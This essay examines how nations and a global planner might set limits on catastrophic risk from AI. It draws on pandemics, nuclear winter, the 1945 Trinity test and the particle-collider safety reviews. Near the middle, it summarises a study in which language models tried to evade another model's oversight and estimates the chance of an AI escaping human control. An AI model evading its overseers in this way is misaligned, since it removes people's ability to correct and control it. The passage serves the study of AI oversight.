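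Age explains part of this pattern. In New York City in spring 2020, the virus killed 0.06% of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% of those over 75 (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023, *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*). Countries with young populations therefore had some protection. Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, used only age, sex and existing illness to predict that the virus would kill 0.11% of infected people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. They treat the figures for poorer countries as lower bounds, because the underlying data come from places with advanced health systems. But even with advanced hospitals, infected New Yorkers under 65 died at higher rates than people of the same age in most of the other populations compared.

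A pandemic that followed COVID-19's pattern but was 100 times as deadly would kill about 28% of Americans and 19% of all people. The American government would accept at most a 58% risk of such a catastrophe, while a planner acting for the whole world would accept up to 72% if the gains from AI were fully shared with other countries. In that case, the American government would be more cautious than is best for the world.

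But someone might engineer a pathogen that kills the young as easily as the old, and poorer countries would then lose the protection of having younger populations. The 1918 influenza pandemic may be a better guide to that case. It killed about 1% of the world's people, and death rates were much lower in Europe and North America than in Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. *Major Issues and Challenges of Influenza Pandemic Preparedness in Developing Countries* suggests poor medical care, crowded housing and malnutrition as possible reasons, but says the cause is not entirely clear.

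Income is also a poor predictor of pandemic deaths in individual countries. According to *Severe mortality impact of the 1957 influenza pandemic in Chile*, death rates in that pandemic differed 70-fold between countries, and measures of development explained only 35% to 77% of the variation. A government therefore can't be confident in advance that its own country would have a low death rate.

### Attacks on infrastructure

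The argument that poorer countries would suffer more from attacks on power, water and hospitals rests more on reasoning than on data. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make it most fully in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They expect AI to automate the search for weaknesses in computer systems and to run many attacks at once. AI could also make attackers harder to identify, which might encourage attacks on countries that aren't involved in a dispute.

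Governments in the Global South, which Abungu and colleagues define as excluding China, have few ways to protect themselves. These governments lack money and AI experts, and in late 2024 the researchers knew of no regulator there that had investigated the use of AI. Blocking a dangerous system would achieve little, because people can get around the block with a virtual private network and the data centres may be abroad. Repairs might also take longer in a country with few engineers.

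K can include catastrophes short of extinction if it counts what survivors lose as well as deaths. Suppose an attack kills nobody but halves consumption for one year in the developer nation and for five years abroad. At a discount rate of 3%, an American loses about as much utility as from a 0.3% chance of death, and a person abroad loses about as much as from a 2% chance. The nation would accept a 99% risk of this attack for a tenfold gain. The planner would accept a 96% risk if everyone gained, but only about 50% if nobody abroad did. Even a severe attack therefore matters little in the model unless many people die, the damage lasts for years or the gains are small.

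Rich countries may be more exposed, however, because more of their people and services depend on the internet. Developer nations will probably be among the first to hand their hospitals, payments and power stations to AI agents, and countries that do this would have the most to lose if those agents failed together. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens therefore has good reason to guard against such a failure.

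### Wars in which AI plays a part

Most armed conflicts take place in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and Abungu and colleagues expect AI to make them more frequent and more destructive. Autonomous weapons put fewer soldiers at risk, so starting a war does less political damage to leaders. Small groups could also launch attacks that used to need an army.

Some researchers doubt that armed groups in poor countries could obtain such weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign powers often arm the sides they favour, that groups can adapt or smuggle commercial systems, and that prices will fall. Critics have accused Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of supplying drones and other weapons in Sudan's war.

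A developer nation might lose nobody in such a war. Its K would then be zero, and the formula would give it a limit of 100%, however many people died abroad. Abungu and colleagues call mass deaths in the Global South "particularly unjust" when rich countries develop the technology and receive most of the benefit. The planner's calculation leaves out that objection because it gives every death the same weight, no matter who caused it.

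In July 2026, an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control over decisions about their use (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). In a nuclear war, the main danger to countries far from the fighting is famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and crops would fail.

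Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict* reports a modelling study which estimated that the most extreme war between India and Pakistan would kill 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia 5 billion. Food-importing countries in Africa and the Middle East would be hit hardest, while Australia and New Zealand would do best.

A smaller war between India and Pakistan resembles the example of 2% and 20%. In the study's two smallest scenarios, between about 255 million and 926 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. The United States could still feed its people if they ate half of the grain that now goes to livestock. If a developer nation's AI made such a war more likely, little of the harm would fall on its own citizens.

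Part of that inequality would come from decisions about trade. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* explains that the study assumes countries stop exporting food. If everyone shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for the whole world even in the worst India–Pakistan war. The number of deaths abroad would therefore depend partly on whether exporters such as the United States kept selling food.

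A war between the United States and Russia would kill Americans through both attacks and famine. Crops would fail worst in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where the United States, Russia and China grow most of their food. If such a war killed 95% of Americans and 60% of people abroad, the national limit would be 29%, close to its value for extinction, while the planner's would be 44% under full diffusion and 3% with no gains abroad. A government that feared this war would be at least as careful as the planner if it shared AI's benefits with other countries.

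The famine figures are uncertain. Shulman and Thornley note that some researchers doubt the smoke would have such severe effects. Shulman thinks the risk of a nuclear winter is lower than these studies suggest, though he and Thornley still expect billions of deaths from a US-Russia war. The summary of CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a lecture on these estimates by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions. It says that environmental damage and social collapse could kill ten times as many, but that those deaths are difficult to predict.

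Harm could also spread without a nuclear winter. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices and bring down water and power systems far from any explosion. Poor households, which spend a larger share of their income on food, would be least able to cope.

### When people survive but one group rules

AI could also give one state, or a few people within it, lasting power over everybody else without anyone dying. Abungu and colleagues describe how a government could use AI agents to watch dissidents continuously, censor what they write and send them threats. Autocrats might prefer machines to soldiers, because machines would be less likely to disobey out of conscience or to overthrow them. Abungu and colleagues think the Global South is especially vulnerable because many countries there have recent histories of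 dictatorship, weak courts and poorly funded civil society groups.

A developer nation might count domination over other countries as a success, because its own citizens could be richer and safer from attack and the national risk limit counts only them. Its leaders might also believe that they would rule well, or that a rival would otherwise rule their country. The rival might fear this outcome more than any other.

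Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10% and that, if people survive, the developer nation either shares AI's gains with everyone or keeps them and dominates the world. Its own citizens' consumption rises tenfold in both cases. With γ at 1, the nation should go ahead however likely domination is, because 10% is below its limit of 27.7%. The planner's answer depends on what domination does to people abroad:

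- If it halves their consumption, the planner should refuse once the overall chance of domination passes 56%.
- If it takes away half the utility of their lives, through fear and lost freedom as well as poverty, the planner should refuse once the chance passes 36%.

The second case is harder to measure because a formula based on consumption has no term for freedom. It is also probably more realistic, since a ruler with powerful AI could feed everyone well and still allow them no say in how they lived.

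If a small group ruled its own country too, most citizens would be among the losers. Suppose this would halve the utility of their lives. With the same 10% chance of extinction, the nation should refuse to go ahead once the chance of such a takeover passed about 28%. People who expected to be in the ruling group would still want to go ahead. A government that measured success by national power could miss this danger to its citizens.

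The risk of domination also complicates the race between the United States and China. In Gan's model, a careful leader does the most good if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. To do that, it would probably need the power to stop any other country from building such a system. That power could protect everyone from extinction, but it could also let one government control everyone.

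## The 1945 Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

The United States once went ahead with a project that some of its scientists had feared might kill everyone on Earth. In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb worried that it might set the air on fire. They concluded that it would not, and on July 16, 1945, they exploded a bomb in New Mexico in a test code-named Trinity. According to a later account, one of the project's leaders had set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk. If that is true, it is an early example of a numerical limit on catastrophe risk.

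### Teller's worry and the decision to go on

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Light atoms can release energy by joining together, which is called fusion, but only at enormous temperatures. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

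In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of physicists in Berkeley to study the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already exploring a fusion weapon, as Horgan recounts in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Teller asked whether the atomic bomb might also start fusion in the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. Hydrogen in the sea was another possible fuel for fusion.

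Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in 1982 (quoted in *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Nautilus, 2023). But Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was a leading expert on how very hot gases cool. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to the summer of 1942, while the Nautilus article puts it a year later.

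Compton and Oppenheimer feared that Germany was building a bomb too, so they decided to continue while others studied the risk. They didn't have to decide yet how much risk to accept, because only an explosion could ignite the air, and the scientists had about three years to calculate the risk.

Secret experiments at a particle accelerator at the University of Notre Dame confirmed Compton's estimates of how fast a fireball would lose energy, according to Wiescher in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Although Bethe's estimates showed that the bomb would not be hot enough to ignite the atmosphere, Wiescher and Langanke say that without those measurements the scientists could not call ignition impossible.

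By the day of the test, ignition had become a joke, and Fermi reportedly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. He may also have had real doubts. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), an opinion piece, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account that Fermi worried about undiscovered phenomena. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the air had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than expected.

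The scientists were much less certain about the size of the explosion. Their guesses in a betting pool ran from zero to 18,000 tons of TNT, and many were only a few hundred tons, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How They Built the Bomb*. The actual yield was about 20,000 tons.

### Why the air did not catch fire

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument against ignition in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier version in 1943 but never published it, so it is unclear how closely LA-602 matches the reasoning the scientists relied on before Trinity.

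Fusion in air, like a fire, spreads only if the burning part heats the next part faster than heat escapes. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) as fast-moving fragments, which heat the surrounding gas. Some of that heat passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. Ignition is possible only at a temperature where fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

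Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a "safety factor", the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. A value above 1 means the reaction dies out. Where they lacked data, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch and that every reaction releases the maximum energy.

Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1. It fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which they called "disquieting". But 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees, and an atomic bomb heats the air to only a few million. To get that hot, the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In such a large fireball, X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more of the electrons' energy, which would increase the safety factor. Trinity was therefore much further from igniting the air than the figure of 1.6 suggests.

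The report ended less confidently than this suggests. It could not rule out some "less simple mode of burning", and it warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

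Later work supported LA-602's conclusion. Wiescher and Langanke report that in the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion with a new accelerator and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered.

Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory returned to the question in 1979, in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion "under any circumstances". The oceans would need to contain 20 times as much deuterium as they do, and igniting them would still take a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

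### Three in a million

The famous threshold of about three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been higher than that. She added that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

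Compton's figure has no clear source. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that LA-602 contains no probability, and no result from which anyone could derive one. The calculation compares energy gained with energy lost, so it shows whether the reaction would spread, not how likely that is. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

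Compton had also given a stricter rule in his 1956 memoir, that the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. He wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, reportedly forbade the test unless scientists declared the risk to be zero. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place.

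However, Compton lived until 1962 and apparently never corrected the article, though it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's lives. Kent infers that Compton did say what it reported, and that he thought a risk of three in a million was close to the limit of what was acceptable. That seems plausible, but it is evidence of what Compton thought in the 1950s, and there is no sign that anyone applied the number before the test.

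Compton's limit of three in a million is extremely cautious by the standards of the models described earlier. Suppose that Nazi rule would have halved the utility of every American's life, and that building the bomb first made Nazi rule 10 percentage points less likely. A government that maximised its citizens' expected utility would have accepted a risk of about 5%, some 17,000 times Compton's limit. Three in a million would have been the break-even point if the bomb had reduced the chance of Nazi rule by only six in a million.

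Compton's remark about ending humanity suggests that he would have been so much stricter because he thought extinction was far worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones's formula leaves out this view.

### Who decided, and who was never asked

Only a few physicists and Groves weighed the risk. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that there is no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian leaders. If he is right, the elected government never chose a limit on the risk it would accept.

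There is better evidence that Hitler heard about a similar danger. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction might continue without stopping, and got no definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea. Speer's question was about fission, though, and fear of a runaway reaction did not end the German project. According to Nautilus, the German scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

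By 1942, Germany had mostly given up on the bomb, according to Inside Science. The Americans did not know this, and their main reason for continuing was to beat Germany. In the race models described earlier, a nation's limit rises because of what it believes about its rival, whether or not the belief is true.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity, so the bomb's only remaining use in the war was against Japan. Officials sent word of the test's success to President Truman as he prepared to meet Allied leaders at Potsdam, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Over the Desert, A Nuclear Dawn*. The United States and its allies then demanded that Japan surrender. Defeating Japan sooner was a smaller gain than keeping the bomb from Hitler, so a government weighing risk against gain should have accepted less risk of igniting the atmosphere after May. This would probably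 have made no difference, because the physicists already thought ignition was practically impossible.

Britain was the only ally with a formal say over the bomb's use. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States needed British consent to use the bomb against another country, and Britain gave it in July 1945. The agreement did not cover tests such as Trinity. The Soviet Union was also an ally, but Truman did not tell Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon until after Trinity.

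About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. At Compton's figure, the test would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, roughly 420 of them American. A global planner might not have been more cautious than the United States. People under German or Japanese occupation had more to gain from an early Allied victory than Americans did. People in neutral countries had less to gain, and the test's success led to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed at least 150,000 people by Nautilus' count.

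Radioactive dust was a much more likely danger to families near the test site than ignition of the atmosphere. The National Security Archive reports that medical specialists warned officials about the dust before the test. One memorandum predicted that it might fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. Groves gave some attention to precautions because he wanted to avoid lawsuits, but he was determined to keep the test secret, and nobody asked the residents whether they accepted the risk.

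The public heard about the possibility of ignition before the 1946 tests in the Pacific, one of which was underwater. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if the safety argument later proved flimsy. William Blandy, the admiral in charge, assured people that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water. He was right, but outsiders could not check the reasoning in LA-602, which stayed secret until the 1970s.

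### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". They describe the story behind the name as apocryphal and give its figure as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's.

Engels and colleagues tested whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Language models played four games in which one model tried to evade another's oversight. From the results, the researchers estimated how often a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger system, would succeed. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first supervisor on the rating system used in chess, they estimated that oversight would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. They say the games are too simple to give a real estimate of the Compton constant,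 but that more realistic tests could provide one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this programme among promising ways to assess the risk.

The name "Compton constant" is slightly misleading, because the constant is an estimate of how much risk there is, while Buck's three in a million was a limit on how much risk to accept. A government that knew the constant exactly would still have to decide whether it was low enough.

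Unlike the danger from a single test, the danger from AI may recur. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life" as the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50%. If developers ran one chain of oversight a year, each with a three-in-a-million risk of losing control, the half-life would be about 231,000 years. With a 10% risk each time, it would be 6.6 years.

As the estimates given earlier show, experts disagree far more about the risk of an AI catastrophe than physicists did about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate every uncertain quantity and still show that the reaction would die out. No one has an equivalent calculation for AI, and the most pessimistic assumptions about it lead to near-certain disaster.

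Engels and colleagues point to industries that already have numerical limits on risk. In the United States, aircraft must have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour, and nuclear reactors must have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage each year. Engels and colleagues do not propose a limit for AI.

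## Safety reviews of particle colliders, 1999 to 2010

Fifty-four years after the Trinity test, physicists again had to say whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. The question arose for two particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei at much higher energies. It belongs to CERN, a research organisation that had 20 European member countries at the time. The safety reviews of both colliders were public, so outsiders could check the reasoning, whereas LA-602 stayed secret for decades.

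### What people feared

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, a reader who worried that the RHIC collider at Brookhaven might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article by Eric Johnson, describes what followed. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not a credible danger, but that RHIC might produce "strangelets". Although he thought a disaster implausible, the media took up the idea. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the risks.

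A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged one would attract nuclei, convert them into strange matter and grow, until the Earth became a ball about 100 metres across. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a report to Brookhaven by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for this. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps would have to last long enough to do harm, the stable kind would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC would have to make such a strangelet. They considered each condition unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two.

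The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and an energetic enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Black holes became the main worry about the LHC. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC can't produce them, because each collision releases only about as much energy as two mosquitoes colliding. But some newer theories add extra dimensions of space, which could make gravity strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to produce microscopic black holes.

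### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles that arrive from space at close to the speed of light, and some carry far more energy than any accelerator can provide. If collisions at these energies could destroy planets or stars, they should have done so long ago.

For vacuum decay, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10^47 comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 in ten years, and dividing the second number by the first puts the risk below 2 in 10^36. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays had already produced about 100,000 times as many comparable collisions on the Earth as the LHC's whole programme would, and a billion times as many on the Sun.

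The comparison with cosmic rays is weaker for strangelets and black holes because those made in a collider could be much slower. A cosmic ray usually hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies on at nearly the speed of light, while two beams that meet head-on can leave their products almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth. The survival of the Earth and Moon is therefore less evidence that a collider's slow products are safe.

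Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions that also leave slow products. They found them in space, where two cosmic rays of similar energy occasionally meet head-on. Their argument has four steps:

- A slow strangelet would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed a star.
- It would then convert the star into strange matter, in an explosion like a supernova.
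- A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again.
- The chance of making a dangerous strangelet must therefore be below 1 in 10^19 per collision. RHIC would make 20 billion collisions a year, so the yearly risk is below two in a billion.

Jaffe and colleagues accept that this limit too would fail if a strangelet lasted long enough to do harm at RHIC but decayed before it could reach a star. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) describes several more ways the limits could fail, though none of them weakens the theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets harmless or impossible to make.

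The supernova argument is also much weaker for the LHC's lead collisions, because cosmic rays with that much energy are rarer. Dar and colleagues estimated that the safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller than at RHIC, which raises the upper limit on the risk to roughly one in 10,000 a year. They recommended finding a better argument.

By 2008, CERN's argument that the LHC was safe rested partly on measurements from RHIC. These fitted a simple model in which particles emerge as if from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Strangelets would fall apart in such heat, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. They concluded that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to produce strangelets. This evidence was available only because RHIC had already run.

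### Black holes that never evaporate

The argument for ruling out dangerous black holes changed as physics changed. Wilczek's reasons for ruling them out in 1999 rested on assumptions that string theory later undermined, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). CERN's 2003 review relied instead on Hawking radiation, which should make small black holes evaporate almost at once. Most physicists believe Hawking radiation exists, but nobody had observed it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that these changes show the LHC's safety was a more complicated question than it seemed, not that the LHC is dangerous.

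*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) considered what would happen if black holes made in a collider did not evaporate as Hawking predicted. Electrically charged ones would cause no concern, because cosmic rays would already have made others that stopped inside the Earth and Sun, and both have survived. Neutral ones needed a longer argument.

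In theories that allow the LHC to make black holes, gravity is unusually strong at short distances and becomes normal beyond a "crossover" distance. If the crossover is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer to grow dangerous than the Sun has left to shine. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. When unsure, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided a further check.

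### How small a risk has to be

Adrian Kent, the Cambridge physicist who traced Compton's figure, objected to how the RHIC reviewers described their results. Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that upper limits on the chance of catastrophe as high as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get expected deaths. The table uses the revised limits for ten years of running and adds the American share of expected deaths, assuming 280 million Americans.

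| Evidence | Risk is below | Expected deaths at that limit | Of which American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon's survival, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| Supernova rate, fast destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 | 6 |
| Supernova rate, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 | 560 |
| Moon's survival, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 2,800 |

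Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. He also compared the limits with British rules on radioactive waste, which aim to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. The same standard for the world's population would require a risk below 1 in 10^15 a year. The limit of one in 50 million over ten years is about two million times higher. Counting future generations would make the standard another ten million times stricter.

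The Moon's survival is also only weak evidence against a small risk of disaster at RHIC. On the review's original and most cautious figures, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so its survival rules that out. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

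After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues tightened their limits tenfold, removed the reassuring phrases and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had based its approval of RHIC partly on the first version of their review. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again, and its website still linked to that version in April 2003.

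Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova limit, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the limit by the world's population was "absurd". A better reply, which Kent accepts, is that the limits show only how much risk the evidence fails to exclude, and the real risk may be zero. Jaffe and colleagues say they never relied mainly on cosmic rays, because several independent theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong before RHIC could be dangerous. They add that no limit holds if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

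Some people at CERN and Brookhaven proposed an "asteroid test", which would accept an experiment if its chance of causing extinction was lower than that of an asteroid doing so, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent rejected the test, arguing that an unavoidable danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one. The fact that everyone dies eventually would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

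Kent was right that the limits alone could not justify the experiment. That left the decision resting on how far to trust the theory.

### When the argument itself might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk assumes the calculation is right. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

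Suppose a report estimates the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Errors are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The supernova argument has around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

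Ord and colleagues' example for the LHC assumes a willingness to accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the part of the risk that comes from flawed safety arguments must then be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They found no good reason to be that confident, and recommended more work before the LHC started.

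Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for reducing this problem by arranging their arguments so that the third matters only if the first two fail. They also suggest that one team should try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally. They accept that their own paper may be wrong, but even a 90% chance of that would lower the one-in-a-million figure only to about one in 10 million.

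The weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody can measure. Most mistakes in such an argument would not mean that the machine is dangerous. In Ord and colleagues' own example, the argument was flawed but its conclusion held. RHIC had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to observe the alternative. They corrected for this with estimates of when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

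### What the knowledge was worth

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner did a cost-benefit analysis of RHIC and concluded it was probably not worth the risk. Such an analysis requires a probability of disaster, but the reviewers had given only upper limits. It also requires a value for discoveries that nobody can predict. According to *The Black Hole Case*, physicists build colliders to understand nature, and useful by-products such as proton therapy for cancer are exceptions.

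If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-50-million risk of death costs an American 20 cents, so RHIC would pass the test if its discoveries were worth at least that much to each citizen. At the weakest limit on the risk, one in 100,000, they would have to be worth $100 to each citizen, or $28 billion across the country. For comparison, the US government put the cost of building the LHC at $5.84 billion.

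RHIC's results were open to scientists everywhere, so population cancels out here as it did for AI, provided that people abroad valued both the knowledge and their own lives as much as Americans did. If only Americans had benefited, the planner's limit would have been about 21 times lower.

### Why the courts declined to decide

Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the LHC until US agencies had assessed its environmental effects. The judge dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), because the law covered only "major Federal actions". The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and had no vote at CERN. She wrote that the debate concerned more than just physicists but belonged in politics.

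The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit also rejected the case, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The judges held that fear of a speculative harm gave Wagner no right to sue, and that a ruling would not affect CERN, which was not a party to the case. The second reason would not have applied to a case against RHIC, which was an American machine, but the first probably would have.

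European courts also declined to intervene. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the LHC's start in September 2008, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. In Germany, a woman asked the courts to make the government press CERN to limit the collider's energy. The constitutional court rejected her complaint, saying she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about" (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010; translation from *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010).

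The German judges did, however, state a standard. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and scientists must be able to "practically exclude" an apocalyptic outcome before a project goes ahead. The judges held that all citizens must bear the uncertainties that lie beyond present knowledge. They left the weighing of scientific opinion to the government, provided that it had done the work responsibly. In this case most scientists considered the feared events disproved, while the minority argued only that nobody had ruled them out.

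AI would have trouble meeting that standard, because the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, which is too high to be practically excluded. But a court might still not intervene if it left the assessment to the government.

### Reviewers close to the project

The laboratories chose their own reviewers. CERN commissioned the 2008 review, and four of the review's five authors worked there. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, also co-wrote the analysis of stable black holes. In a talk that year, he said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". The three physicists who proposed the supernova limit were also at CERN when they wrote their paper, and CERN's own collider faced similar questions.

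Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had discussed RHIC with seemed more worried about public relations than complete objectivity. That is one person's impression. The reviewers would have died in a disaster along with everyone else, but they stood to gain more than other people from the experiments. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the project, and he wanted limits on risk to be agreed before anyone calculated the risk.

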